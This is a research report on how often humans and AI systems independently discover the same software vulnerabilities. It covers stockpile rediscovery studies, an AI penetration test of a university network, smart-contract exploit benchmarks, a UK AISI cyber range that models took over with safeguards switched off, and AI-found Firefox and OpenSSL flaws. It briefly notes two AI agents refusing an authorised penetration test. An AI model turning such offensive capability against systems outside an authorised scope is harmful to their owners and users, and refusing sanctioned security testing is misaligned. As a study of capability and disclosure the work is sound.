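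Two features of the data raise these rates. An exploit may chain several vulnerabilities together, and it counts as dead once an outsider publishes any one of them. Leaving out the flaws that rewrites removed also makes publication look more common than it was across the whole collection. However, other people may have found some of the "secret" flaws and kept quiet too, which would make the rates too low.

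BUSBY's records also show that repeated finds can be hard to recognise. One analyst found a vulnerability in the 32-bit version of a system in 2005 and the same one in the 64-bit version three years later. Another built three exploits that relied on a single vulnerability, which became clear only when a public advisory described it. Near misses were also common. For 24 of the exploits, someone had published a different flaw in the same stretch of code. More than a third of those exploits still worked afterwards, so people searching the right code often missed BUSBY's flaw.

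### Easy flaws and hard ones

The browser and phone data give a more direct sign that some flaws are much easier to find than others. If every flaw in a product were equally likely to attract another report, few would attract two. Using the rediscovery rates from Herr and colleagues, one can calculate how often a third finder should turn up by chance:

| Software | Rediscovered flaws with a third finder or more | Expected if all flaws were equally easy to find |
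|---|---|---|
| Chrome | about 20% | 6% |
| Firefox | about 30% | 7% |
| Android | about 30% | 12% |

One vulnerability had 11 duplicate reports. The observed shares are two to four times what they would be if every flaw were equally hard to find. Aliases and differences in how long each flaw stayed open may explain part of this excess, but it would take a lot of aliases to explain a gap that large.

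In Chrome, other people had reported 6.9% of the flaws within a month of the first report, 9.5% within three months and 10.2% within a year. The increase slows partly because patches stop further reports. To allow for this, Atefi and colleagues looked each day only at the flaws that were still unpatched. The chance of a second report still dropped quickly over the first few days, then settled into a long tail. They infer that people find a limited pool of flaws quickly, and that the rest may stay hidden for a long time.

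Second reports may also cluster early because people tend to search in the same places at the same time. Ozment lists several reasons for this. Researchers use similar tools, and the security-critical part of a product may be small. A new type of flaw or a new kind of target sets off a rush, as happened when researchers published 22 vulnerabilities in graphics libraries between August and October 2004. Many users of a new product also run into the same obvious mistakes. A rush would produce many second reports in the first weeks even if all the flaws were equally hard to find. None of the studies can fully separate the two explanations.

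Nobody has found a reliable way to tell in advance which flaws other people will find. Ablon and Bogart compared types of vulnerability, platforms, and open and closed source code, and found no significant difference in how long flaws stayed secret, though with 63 disclosures they could have detected only a large one. Atefi and colleagues did find differences between types. Permission problems were rediscovered most often in Chromium, and faulty type conversions were rediscovered most often in Firefox.

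A flaw's severity is a poor predictor of whether a second researcher will find it. In Chromium, critical flaws had the highest rediscovery rate, perhaps because they earn the largest rewards, but low-severity flaws were rediscovered more often than high and moderate ones. Of the three severity tiers Bugcrowd reported, the most severe had the lowest rate.

Unequal difficulty also limits how far these rates apply to AI. A rediscovery rate is based on flaws that somebody has already found, and those are easier to find than average. In the earlier example, where a searcher has a 41% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 1% chance of finding each hard one, the searcher finds 5% of all flaws but 34% of those that another such searcher has found. If an AI system found only hard flaws, the same searcher would find 1% of them. A human–human rate therefore predicts fairly well how often people will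 find an AI's discoveries only if the AI finds much the same mixture of easy and hard flaws as people do.

### Why the rates differ

The main results look less contradictory when set beside the period each one covers:

| Source | Which flaws | Period covered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft flaws with a credited finder | First report to patch | 7.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | Mostly high and critical flaws in four products | First report to patch | 12.7% |
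| Atefi and colleagues | Browser flaws of all severities | First report to patch | 4.3–12.4% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Everything in a private stockpile | A typical year | 5.8% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Dated flaws from the same stockpile | First year after discovery | 20% |

Even for a single browser, the estimated rediscovery rate depends on which flaws and years a study covers. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner found a rate of 4.6% for Chrome, Atefi and colleagues found 8.63% for Chromium's stable releases, and Herr and colleagues found 10.8%. Herr and colleagues counted only serious flaws, which may attract more researchers. The three studies also cover different years, and the number of people looking for flaws changed over time. In 2009, the year after Chrome's first release, Herr and colleagues recorded no rediscoveries.

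The studies disagree most about the first 90 days. Within three months, Herr and colleagues had seen second reports for 9.5% of Chrome flaws and 20.2% of Android flaws, and they doubted that the true rate could be under 1%, as the RAND figures seemed to imply. But RAND's 0.87% is the share of the whole stockpile, old flaws included, that became public in a typical 90-day period. Herr and colleagues misread it as the chance of rediscovery within 90 days of the first discovery.

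Using the median also lowers the figure. With checks every 30 days, the median is zero because at least half of those periods passed without a flaw becoming public, but that doesn't mean the monthly risk was zero.

For newly found flaws, the 20% first-year rate is about 5% per 90 days if spread evenly over the year. This reduces the gap with Chrome from elevenfold to about twofold. Delay probably explains some of the remaining gap. Herr and colleagues count a rediscovery from the date of the second report, but a rediscovery of a BUSBY flaw counts only once the flaw is public. If an outsider finds a flaw three weeks after BUSBY does and the maker takes 81 days to patch it (Chromium's average for stable releases), the rediscovery won't show up within 90 days.

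The private flaws may also have been harder to find. BUSBY wanted flaws it could turn into working exploits, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups look for different vulnerabilities from public bug hunters and use different methods. This is plausible, because Atefi and colleagues found that browser makers' own teams and outside hunters report significantly different kinds of flaw. In Chromium, Google's own teams most often reported errors at the boundaries of memory buffers, while outsiders most often reported the use of pointers to memory that the program had already released. Groups with different habits will find fewer of the same flaws, even if they are equally skilled.

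### Finds that both sides keep secret

Every rate so far counts a shared discovery only if at least one finder made the flaw public. These rates don't measure how often two secretive groups hold the same flaw, and Ablon and Bogart had no second stockpile to compare with the one they studied. They thought this overlap might be higher than the rate they measured, because such groups want similar flaws and use similar methods. It might also be lower, because a group that already has a few working exploits for a product has little reason to look for more.

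Leaks occasionally provide evidence of rediscovery. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency, and the leak included five serious vulnerabilities. According to Herr and colleagues, one of the five had already appeared in other people's attacks, and the software's maker had patched it. That is a rate of 20%, but with only five cases the 95% interval is about 0.5% to 72%, and nobody outside the agency knows how typical the five were.

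In one case from cryptography, the first finders eventually came forward. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking a cipher by tracking how small differences between messages affect the encrypted text. They noticed that the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher IBM had designed in the 1970s, resisted the attack surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers, explained that IBM's team had known about the technique by 1974, had built the cipher to withstand it, and had kept quiet after talking to the National Security Agency. The public record therefore showed no discoverer until 1990, and only Biham and Shamir until 1994.

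## Tests that set humans and AI on the same target

The direct way to check whether an AI and human researchers find a similar mixture of flaws is to give both the same system, keep them apart and compare their lists. Lin, Jones and colleagues did this on a live network for *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025).

### Ten professionals and an AI agent on a university network

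The target was a large research university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Nobody had planted flaws in it. The university already scanned it for vulnerabilities every month and had strict rules about patching.

The ten human participants were security professionals, and several had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Each received $2,000, a student-level account and a virtual machine with standard hacking tools. They could actively work for up to ten hours over four days.

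The main AI system was ARTEMIS, which Lin and colleagues built for the study. In it, a supervising language model assigns tasks to other models that work in parallel, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version, A1, used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout. The other, A2, rotated between supervising models from three companies and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the tasks. Both ran for 16 hours, but Lin and colleagues counted only the first ten.

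Together, the humans found 49 different flaws, with three to 13 valid findings each. The AI agent A2 had nine valid findings out of 11 submissions and came second on a score that rewarded difficulty and severity. Another agent, A1, had six out of 11. Of the other AI agents, two refused the task, one got stuck while mapping the network, and the rest stopped within two hours with four valid findings each.

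These models date from 2025, and later ones are far more capable. The study is therefore a poor guide to how much AI can find now, but it is still useful for comparing what humans find with what AI finds.

### How far the lists overlap

Lin and colleagues published the title, severity and difficulty of every finding, so an overlap rate can be estimated. The matching below is this report's own and relies on titles from which they had removed most machine names and addresses, so two findings that look alike may concern different machines.

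| A2's valid finding | Closest human finding | Match |
|---|---|---|
| User directory open to anonymous queries | The same flaw, from three people | Clear |
| Management systems with default or no passwords | Default password on a Dell server controller, from six people | Clear |
| Network devices with a default monitoring password | The same flaw, from one person | Clear |
| Shared folder that outsiders could write to | Shared folder open without a login, from one person | Doubtful |
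| Outdated remote-login software on research servers | Several weaknesses in remote-login software, from one person | Doubtful |
| Name servers open to false entries | None | None |
| Anonymous file server that was hosting malware | None | None |
| Lighting controller with open settings | None | None |
| Room-monitoring system with open settings | None | None |

Three clear matches out of nine give an overlap rate of 33%, and counting the two doubtful ones would raise it to 56%. One of the clear matches is also uncertain, because the management systems in A2's finding probably included an old server that, according to Lin and colleagues, no human got into. If the finding concerned only that server, the 33% rate would drop to 22%.

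A1's six valid findings give a similar result. Two have clear human matches: the open shared folders and the default password on a newer Dell controller. A third, the default password on an older Dell controller, is a doubtful match. No human reported the other three, which are minor errors in how websites were set up. The share matched by humans is therefore 33% on the strict count and 50% on the loose count, which includes the doubtful match.

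With so few findings, the rates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for three matches in nine runs from about 7% to 70%.

The same appendix also lets us measure how often the humans matched each other, for comparison with these rates. The ten professionals submitted 69 valid findings. Grouping these by title gives 49 different flaws, the same total that Lin and colleagues report. Only eight of the 49 had more than one finder, but those eight account for 28 of the 69 findings.

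| Whose findings | Compared with | Valid findings | Matched, strict count | Matched, loose count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | All ten professionals | 9 | 33% | 56% |
| A1 | All ten professionals | 6 | 33% | 50% |
| Each professional | The other nine | 69 | 41% | 54% |

On this evidence, the professionals found the flaws ARTEMIS found about as often as they found each other's. The numbers are too small to rule out a large difference, but they give no sign that ARTEMIS was finding a separate class of flaw.

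The professionals' overlap rates varied widely. The top-ranked participant shared only two of 13 findings with anyone else. Two participants had just three valid findings each, all of which other people also reported. We'd expect this if weaker searchers mainly find the easy flaws, so a low overlap rate can be a sign of skill in a human as well as in an AI.

All of these rates also depend on having nine or ten people to compare with. On the strict count, the average professional reported one of A2's nine flaws, or 11%. The average professional also reported about 16% of any one colleague's findings. A company that hired a single tester for ten hours would therefore have missed most of the flaws found by A2 or by any other tester.

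The reverse overlap is much lower. A2 found three to five of the humans' 49 flaws (6% to 10%). That is also normal for this group, since each professional found 2% to 11% of the flaws on the other nine's combined list. A capture-recapture estimate, corrected for small samples, would put the total at roughly 80 to 125 flaws, so everyone was sampling from a large pool.

The professionals had about 100 hours between them and cost $20,000, whereas A2's full run cost $944. For $20,000, A2 could have been run 21 times. Those runs would have repeated many of their finds, but together they would surely have found more of what the professionals found than one run did.

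Two features of the study could have distorted the overlap. IT staff patched the flaws that participants reported, and any patches made during testing would have left later participants with fewer flaws to find. Lin and colleagues also designed a second version of ARTEMIS after comparing the agent's approach with one professional's. The redesign may have made the agent's approach more like a human's, though it wouldn't have given the agent information about any particular flaw.

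### What each side missed

Eight of the ten professionals found that they could take control of a Windows machine through TinyPilot, a device for operating a computer remotely from a web browser, although only seven titles in the appendix clearly describe this flaw. The device did not require a password, so anyone who opened its page could see the Windows machine's screen and use the machine.

ARTEMIS reached the right device but missed the flaw that was most obvious to a person. It worked through text commands and struggled with a graphical page. It searched online for known flaws in TinyPilot, submitted some minor errors it found in the device's web settings, and moved on.

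The reverse happened with Dell's server controllers, which let administrators manage a server remotely. Six professionals got into one that still had its default password. An older controller also had its default password, but its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers couldn't load the page. Lin and colleagues report that the humans gave up at that point. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in by using a command-line tool that could connect despite the outdated encryption.

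Lin and colleagues write that no human found the flaw in the older controller, but their appendix leaves some doubt. One professional's finding is titled "Default Credentials for iDRAC6", which is the older model that A1 also named. Lin and colleagues apparently counted this finding under the newer machine, because they credit six people with that one and only six people reported default passwords on Dell controllers. Either the title gives the wrong model or one human did get into an older controller. Another professional reported that an iDRAC6 was running software with known vulnerabilities. That is a different flaw by the fix test, because updating the software would not change the password, but it suggests that people had noticed the machine.

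The professionals could easily have found the flaw in the older controller. They had the same command-line tool as ARTEMIS and already knew to try default passwords, but they missed the flaw because they were used to working in a browser. ARTEMIS missed the TinyPilot flaw because it was not used to working in one.

The rest of A2's unmatched findings weren't especially difficult either. Lin and colleagues rated how hard each flaw was to detect on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 requires the resources of a state. The name servers and the malware-hosting file server scored 2, which means an ordinary vulnerability scanner could detect them. OpenAI's Codex, one of the weaker agents, also reported the anonymous file access. The lighting controller and the room monitor scored 4. The highest score for any valid finding was 6, for a password that a human found in a public shared folder.

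Some participants may have seen these flaws without reporting them. The instructions suggested prioritizing severe vulnerabilities, and a professional with ten hours might reasonably ignore a lighting controller. Others noticed a lead but never followed it up. One participant spotted a directory server early on and made a note to investigate it later but never did, although colleagues found that it accepted anonymous queries. ARTEMIS was less likely to neglect a lead because it could immediately assign another model to each one.

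Lin and colleagues also tested whether ARTEMIS could find flaws it had missed if it was given hints. They chose four flaws that humans had found, including the one in TinyPilot, and had A1 try each flaw once at each of five levels of help, with up to two hours per attempt. The hints ranged from describing the flaw in detail to only naming the machine. A1 found each flaw at least once and succeeded in eight of the 20 attempts. At the two vaguest levels, it succeeded in at most one of eight attempts (the paper's text and results table differ on one attempt).

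When A1 failed, it had usually found something less important on the same machine and submitted that instead. Lin and colleagues conclude that A1 had the technical skill to carry out the attacks but struggled to recognise what to look for. If so, the reverse overlap should be much higher in tests that point the AI at a system known to have a serious flaw.

### Exploits that attackers had already used

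Humans and AI can be tested on the same smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency on a blockchain. Anyone can read these programs. Thefts from them are also public, so researchers can compile a long list of exploits that people have used.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues built the SCONE-bench benchmark from 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They gave AI agents a contract's source code and a simulated copy of the blockchain as it stood at the time. An agent had an hour to find a flaw and write a program that used it to make money. Each model's score counts its best result in eight attempts.

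Many of these exploits were public before the models' training data ended, so a model might have reproduced some of them from that data. Xiao and colleagues therefore reported separate results for later thefts. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and newer thefts in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*.

| Exploits | AI models | Contracts exploited |
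|---|---|---|
| All 405, from 2020 to 2025 | Ten models combined | 207 (51%) |
| 34 from after the training cutoffs | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 combined | 19 (56%) |
| 20 from after 1 June 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 (65%) |
| 12 reported after 1 January 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 12 (100%) |

The models did no worse on the later thefts, so memory probably contributed little to the result. Xiao and colleagues report that a year earlier, AI could reproduce only 2% of post-cutoff exploits. The perfect score comes from only 12 contracts, and by the same reasoning as the rule of three, the true rate could be as low as 78%. Even that would be far above the 6% to 10% that A2 achieved on the university network.

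Most of that difference comes from the task. The attackers had to pick a vulnerable contract out of millions, whereas the AI agents were given one already known to be vulnerable. The smart-contract figures therefore measure how often AI can find a flaw when given the right contract, which is an upper limit on how often it would have found the same flaw unaided. ARTEMIS, by contrast, had to choose among 8,000 machines.

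They may also overstate how often the AI found the same flaw at all, because SCONE-bench counts an attempt as successful if the agent ends up with enough extra money, whichever flaw it used. Cheng and colleagues report how often models used a different flaw in another benchmark, ExploitGym, where models are told to attack conventional software through a specified vulnerability. Mythos Preview broke into 226 of the benchmark's 898 targets, but used the intended vulnerability in only 157 cases. It got in another way in the other 69 (31%), and the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 21 of its 36 successes.

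Unlike those models, the agents in SCONE-bench had no description of the intended flaw, so they might find other flaws more often. But a smart contract is usually much smaller than an operating system or a browser engine and offers fewer alternatives. Measuring the true reverse overlap would require checking which flaw each successful program used.

It is also becoming harder to tell whether humans found the original exploits. Xiao and colleagues call the attackers of 2025 "presumably" skilled humans. By 2026, any thief could have been using a language model, and if one was, the test compares one AI system with another.

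Cheng and colleagues also describe a case from ExploitBench, which gives models a known vulnerability in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and asks them to build a working attack. The publicly known attacks on one vulnerability worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, had privately discussed the same plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, but they had "quickly dismissed" it as too complex. A comparison of published exploits would therefore have counted the plan as found only by AI, although two people had already thought of it.

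### New flaws that other people then used

Xiao and colleagues also looked for unknown flaws. On 3 October 2025, they ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known vulnerabilities. Both models found two new flaws.

One contract collected trading fees for a token's creator, but if the creator had not named a recipient, anyone could claim the money. Four days after the AI found this flaw, an attacker used it to take about $1,000. Xiao and colleagues had tested only in simulation, which left nothing on the blockchain to copy, so the attacker must have found the flaw independently.

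The other contract had a function that was supposed to calculate a holder's rewards but also credited tokens to whoever used it. Xiao and colleagues could not reach the developers, so they began working with SEAL, a group that responds to cryptocurrency attacks, to rescue the money. Before they had done so, an anonymous person, whom they describe as independent, recovered the funds and returned them to their owners. Other people knew about the flaw by then, so it is harder than in the first case to rule out that this person had a hint.

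One of the two cases is a clear independent find, and the other may be. With only two cases, the 95% interval for a rate of one in two runs from about 1% to 99%. The first case was still strikingly fast. In the studies of human researchers, a second find within four days was uncommon even for popular software, and this contract was obscure.

Smart contracts may be an unusual case, because a flaw in one can be turned directly into money and many people search for such flaws. A theft also shows that someone else found the flaw, whereas a person who finds a flaw in ordinary software can use it for years without appearing on any list.

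Despite the quick theft, attackers may not find every such flaw within days. The flaw in the rewards contract would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June 2025, and it was still there in October, when it was worth about $2,500. Apparently nobody who wanted the money had noticed it when it was most valuable.

We also don't know how the attacker found the fee flaw. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both publicly available by then, and running GPT-5 on a contract cost Xiao and colleagues $1.22 on average. The attacker may have found the flaw by reading the code or by asking one of the same models to look for exploits.

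### Contests with planted flaws, and a network without them

Hacking contests seem well suited to matched comparisons because humans and AI systems can attempt the same puzzles. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) adapts such puzzles to test models. A speaker in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* says that a public contest comes with a human baseline, because many people have already taken part, but that solutions also end up online.

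The baseline shows how quickly people solve a puzzle. It is little help in measuring the overlap between human and AI discoveries, because the puzzle's author planted the flaw, so any AI that finds the intended solution has found something a human already knew. The same applies to the planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated systems that the American defence research agency DARPA concluded in 2025. To test whether AI finds flaws that people have missed, researchers need flaws that nobody planted.

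Zero Energy, AISI's hardest test network, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike earlier test networks, it has no deliberately planted weakness for models to find. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

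The models had only a goal, and they devised their own experiments and tools to reach it. They therefore found routes that a group of specialists had tried to close. One weakness was a mistake in the router's settings that the builders and reviewers had evidently missed. It let the models pass off their traffic as coming from inside the network, which gave them better access at the start than AISI had intended.

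This is weaker evidence of superhuman searching than it may appear. Designing and reviewing a network is different from attacking it, and a professional attacker with several days might have noticed the same router mistake. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, turned off one of Windows's main protections for technical reasons, and provided no defenders. The software lacked patches released since September 2026, so people may have already found and fixed some of the weaknesses elsewhere. The 23 successful runs against one network also amount to a single case if they all relied on the same few weaknesses.

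Some reports contrasted the fastest run, which took just over five hours, with the five months AISI had spent on the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares attacking a network with building one. To measure an overlap rate, professional attackers would need to start from the same position as the models, with a similar budget, and someone would have to compare the weaknesses each side used. Recording only whether both got in would not be enough, since they could have taken different routes.

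## What AI found in code that humans had searched for years

The experiments on shared targets gave people and AI only hours or days to search. People had searched software such as Firefox and OpenSSL for many years, yet AI systems still found hundreds of unreported flaws in it in 2025 and 2026. These results don't directly show how often people and AI find the same flaws, because they exclude flaws that people had already reported. Evidence about overlap has to come from experts' judgements of the flaws and from the few flaws that somebody else turned out to know about.

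### Firefox

Anthropic (2026) first tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could find flaws in old versions of Firefox that people had since reported. This measures how often AI finds flaws that humans also found, which is the reverse of this report's question. The model found "a high percentage" of them, but Anthropic gives no number and warns that descriptions of some of the flaws may have been in the model's training data.

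Anthropic then had the model search the current version of Firefox. Within 20 minutes it reported a flaw in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. Over two weeks it searched nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which makes Firefox. The reports included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them of high severity. Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws that Mozilla fixed in 2025.

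Mozilla then announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had found. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, and described a dozen bugs from its recent AI-assisted work. One was 20 years old. Another, 15 years old, appeared only when several rare conditions in distant parts of the browser coincided. Fuzzers had missed a third for years, though triggering it took little more than a web page with a table of over 65,535 rows.

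Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of them. By Mozilla's rough breakdown, its own staff found about 37 by other means, such as fuzzing, and AI models found the remaining 345 or so. Some of the outsiders may also have used AI.

Neither of Mozilla's posts gives the number of the 271 bugs that outsiders also reported before the fixes came out, though Mozilla could probably produce it, since it checks new findings against known issues. Data from Atefi and colleagues imply that about 0.13% of flaws in stable releases of Firefox received a second report each day. At that rate, about ten of the 271 would have received one within a month, if they were as easy to find as the flaws people usually report.

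Mozilla's logs show that the AI repeatedly tried, without success, an approach that human researchers had already found. Firefox runs web pages in a sandbox, a restricted process meant to contain an attack. Researchers had reported several ways to escape it by tampering with the templates from which JavaScript builds its objects. Mozilla responded by locking those templates, which blocked the whole approach before the AI tried it. In an older version of Firefox, the AI might well have found some of the same flaws as the researchers, although it could have learned the approach from published work.

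### Flaws that lasted for decades

People had also scrutinized OpenSSL for years, especially after Heartbleed. On 27 January 2026, its developers announced twelve new vulnerabilities, all of which the security firm AISLE had found with its AI system. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes the firm as saying that three of the flaws dated from 1998 to 2000, and that one came from SSLeay, the library on which OpenSSL was based. The firm also said that Google and others had audited the code for over two decades and fuzzed it for millions of processor-hours.

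Rescorla put the average time to find a vulnerability at 48.6 months. At that average, if every flaw had the same constant chance of being found, about 0.2% would go unfound for 25 years. OpenSSL would have needed about 1,400 flaws from around 2000 for three to survive that long by chance. This is a rough guide because Rescorla's figure comes from other software, but the three flaws were probably either much harder to find than average or in code that few people read.

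AISLE also received credit for 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities with 2025 catalogue numbers, leaving one for everyone else. Herr and colleagues' data included 57 OpenSSL vulnerabilities from 2014 to 2016. People may have found fewer in 2025 because they had already found most of what they could, or because fewer of them were looking. If others were finding only about one flaw a year, they would have needed many years to find AISLE's 13. The true human rate may have been higher, because anyone who found one of those flaws after AISLE reported it would not have received a new catalogue number.

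The oldest flaws publicised under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, had lasted about as long. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) lists a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and the 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which more than five million automated test runs had missed. Those runs are less impressive than they sound, because a fuzzer can run a faulty line any number of times without triggering the fault if its inputs never have the right values. Five million similar inputs also amount to far fewer than five million independent attempts.

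A flaw's age doesn't prove that nobody knew about it. One reader of Schneier's post asked how AISLE could tell that Google had missed the OpenSSL flaws rather than found them and kept quiet. The reader had no evidence that Google had done so, but the public record can't rule out that somebody found them secretly.

### Could an elite researcher have found them?

Mozilla wrote that it had not seen any bugs "that couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher." This means that humans could have found the bugs in principle. Mozilla's engineers are well placed to judge this, since they have spent years studying reports from some of the best researchers in the field and had to understand these bugs to fix them. But they already knew what the bugs were when they made the judgement. Mozilla does not describe testing it, for example by giving leading researchers the same files without the bug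 reports.

Mozilla evidently didn't expect people to find these bugs soon. It wrote that in 2025 one such bug in software this well defended would have been a "red-alert".

The 271 bugs are too closely related to count as 271 independent trials when estimating what share of such bugs is beyond human reach. One model found all of them in one browser, using one set of tools, and several of the serious bugs Mozilla fixed were in the same old feature. If one bug in a group is within human reach, the others probably are too. If all 271 were independent and none turned out to be beyond human reach, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of 3/271, or about 1.1%, on that share. If they were equivalent to only 20 independent trials, the limit would be about 14%.

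Mozilla's search method also favoured familiar kinds of bug. Its system kept only findings that the model could demonstrate with a working test. Mozilla bases its high-severity ratings on recognisable symptoms, such as a program using memory it has already released. A strange flaw might produce no such symptom and never reach the list. The search did find some less obvious problems, including one that the model found by working out which parts of the browser should trust an image file.

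Even a valid limit of 1.1% would apply only to what people could find. They might actually find nearly all of the bugs within a year, or none of them.

Mozilla doesn't expect AI to start finding bugs beyond human understanding, because its programmers build Firefox from separate parts so that people can reason about whether it works correctly. This makes it "complex, but not arbitrarily complex". That is a good reason to expect that an engineer can understand a bug once somebody has pointed it out, but a weaker reason to expect that anyone would find it. A reader commenting on LWN's *Firefox* (2026) drew the same distinction, writing that a bug people could never find needn't be one that "defies human comprehension". The 15-year-old bug is a good example. Dividing a program into parts helps least when a fault depends on how distant parts interact.

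The same reader noted that a talented person with unlimited time could formally verify everything, meaning they could prove mathematically that all the code meets its specification. Almost any flaw in code therefore counts as findable if effort is unlimited.

Mozilla's argument also depends on people being able to understand the code. Mozilla warns in a footnote that as AI does more of the programming, software may become too complex for people to follow, and bugs may become more complex at least as fast as AI gets better at finding them. A judgement about 20-year-old human-written code is therefore a poor guide to code that AI writes.

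Mozilla also makes the reverse claim, that it knows of no category or complexity of bug that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. If both claims are right, people and AI can find the same kinds of bug, and how many of the same bugs they find depends mainly on how much effort each side makes and where it looks. Outsiders reported 41 bugs in April, but Mozilla doesn't say whether the model had searched the relevant code and missed them.

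### Flaws that somebody else had already found

Anthropic's scan of open-source software has produced a larger set of findings, and it provides some direct evidence of co-discovery. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard:

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
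| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched after the report | 629 |

About 94% of the reviewed findings were real, but that includes bugs that other people had already reported. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these there were. The "withdrawn" category in its ledger of findings doesn't give the number, because according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it combines findings that repeated a known issue with findings that Anthropic retracted or merely edited. The ledger's "duplicate" label doesn't give it either, because it marks cases where Claude found the same bug twice.

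The nearest thing to a count comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a firm that tracks vulnerabilities and attacks. When Garrity examined the ledger, it held 2,736 findings. Maintainers had fixed 202 of them, including 18 that they patched before Anthropic reported them.

Eighteen of 202 is 9%, but this probably overstates the share that somebody else had found, because a finding with an earlier patch counts as fixed immediately, while most of the others were still waiting for a patch. The 18 are only 0.8% of all 2,298 findings that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn. That figure is probably too low, because Anthropic looks for existing fixes before it writes a report (*Project Glasswing*, 2026) and so never reports some of the flaws that others found first. Some of these may be among the 245 withdrawn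 findings. If all 245 repeated known issues, they and the 18 would make up about 10% of the ledger. The share could be higher still if Anthropic dropped other known issues before they reached the ledger.

These figures happen to be close to the rediscovery rates for human researchers, but most of those rates count second reports of a bug that arrive before a patch. The 18 cases are bugs that were patched before Anthropic reported them, sometimes while the finding was waiting for review. Garrity expects more such cases as unreported findings age.

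We also can't assume that people found all 18. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity describes an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it, so in that case two AI systems found the same flaw. A programmer may also have removed a flaw without noticing it while rewriting the code for another reason.

Any overlap rate should also be based on confirmed flaws rather than everything an AI reports. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. According to Garrity, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug, leaving one vulnerability. Dividing by all five would have understated the share of the AI's real finds that people also found.

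Published credits could also provide evidence, but a person credited alongside an AI often worked with it. Of 40 catalogue entries that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic's researchers, ten came from programmes run with outside partners. Ozment checked which shared credits were independent for human finders, but nobody appears to have done the same for credits shared between people and AI.

### A flaw that attackers already held

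In one well-documented case, an AI system found a flaw that attackers already knew about. In 2025, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for vulnerabilities, found the flaw in SQLite, a database program built into many applications. Google's *A summer of security* (2025) describes it as "known only to threat actors", which shows that other people could find it too.

However, Google's threat analysts had provided a lead. They had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw but couldn't identify it, a spokesperson told The Record (*Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*). They passed what they had to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find the flaw. MITRE's catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), credits Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep".

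Google wouldn't describe the clues, so outsiders can't judge how much they helped. Detailed hints made a large difference to ARTEMIS on the university network. Google also looked for the SQLite flaw because attackers had it, so the case can't be used to estimate how often humans independently find what AI finds.

Big Sleep had already found another SQLite flaw in 2024. Google's researchers tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing and failed, according to SecurityWeek. The flaw was in a version that SQLite's developers had not yet released, so the public had little reason to search it.

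### Why later attacks don't count as independent finds

Attackers sometimes use a flaw after an AI has found it. *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 that people had found with AI, and that attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%). The rate for all vulnerabilities was about the same. With only 14 cases, the 95% interval is about 0.8% to 2.2%, and the largest AI bug-hunting programmes began only in April and May.

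The 1.3% suggests that AI-discovered flaws are about as useful to attackers as other flaws. It doesn't measure how often humans independently find the same flaws as AI, because most attacks come after a flaw is public.

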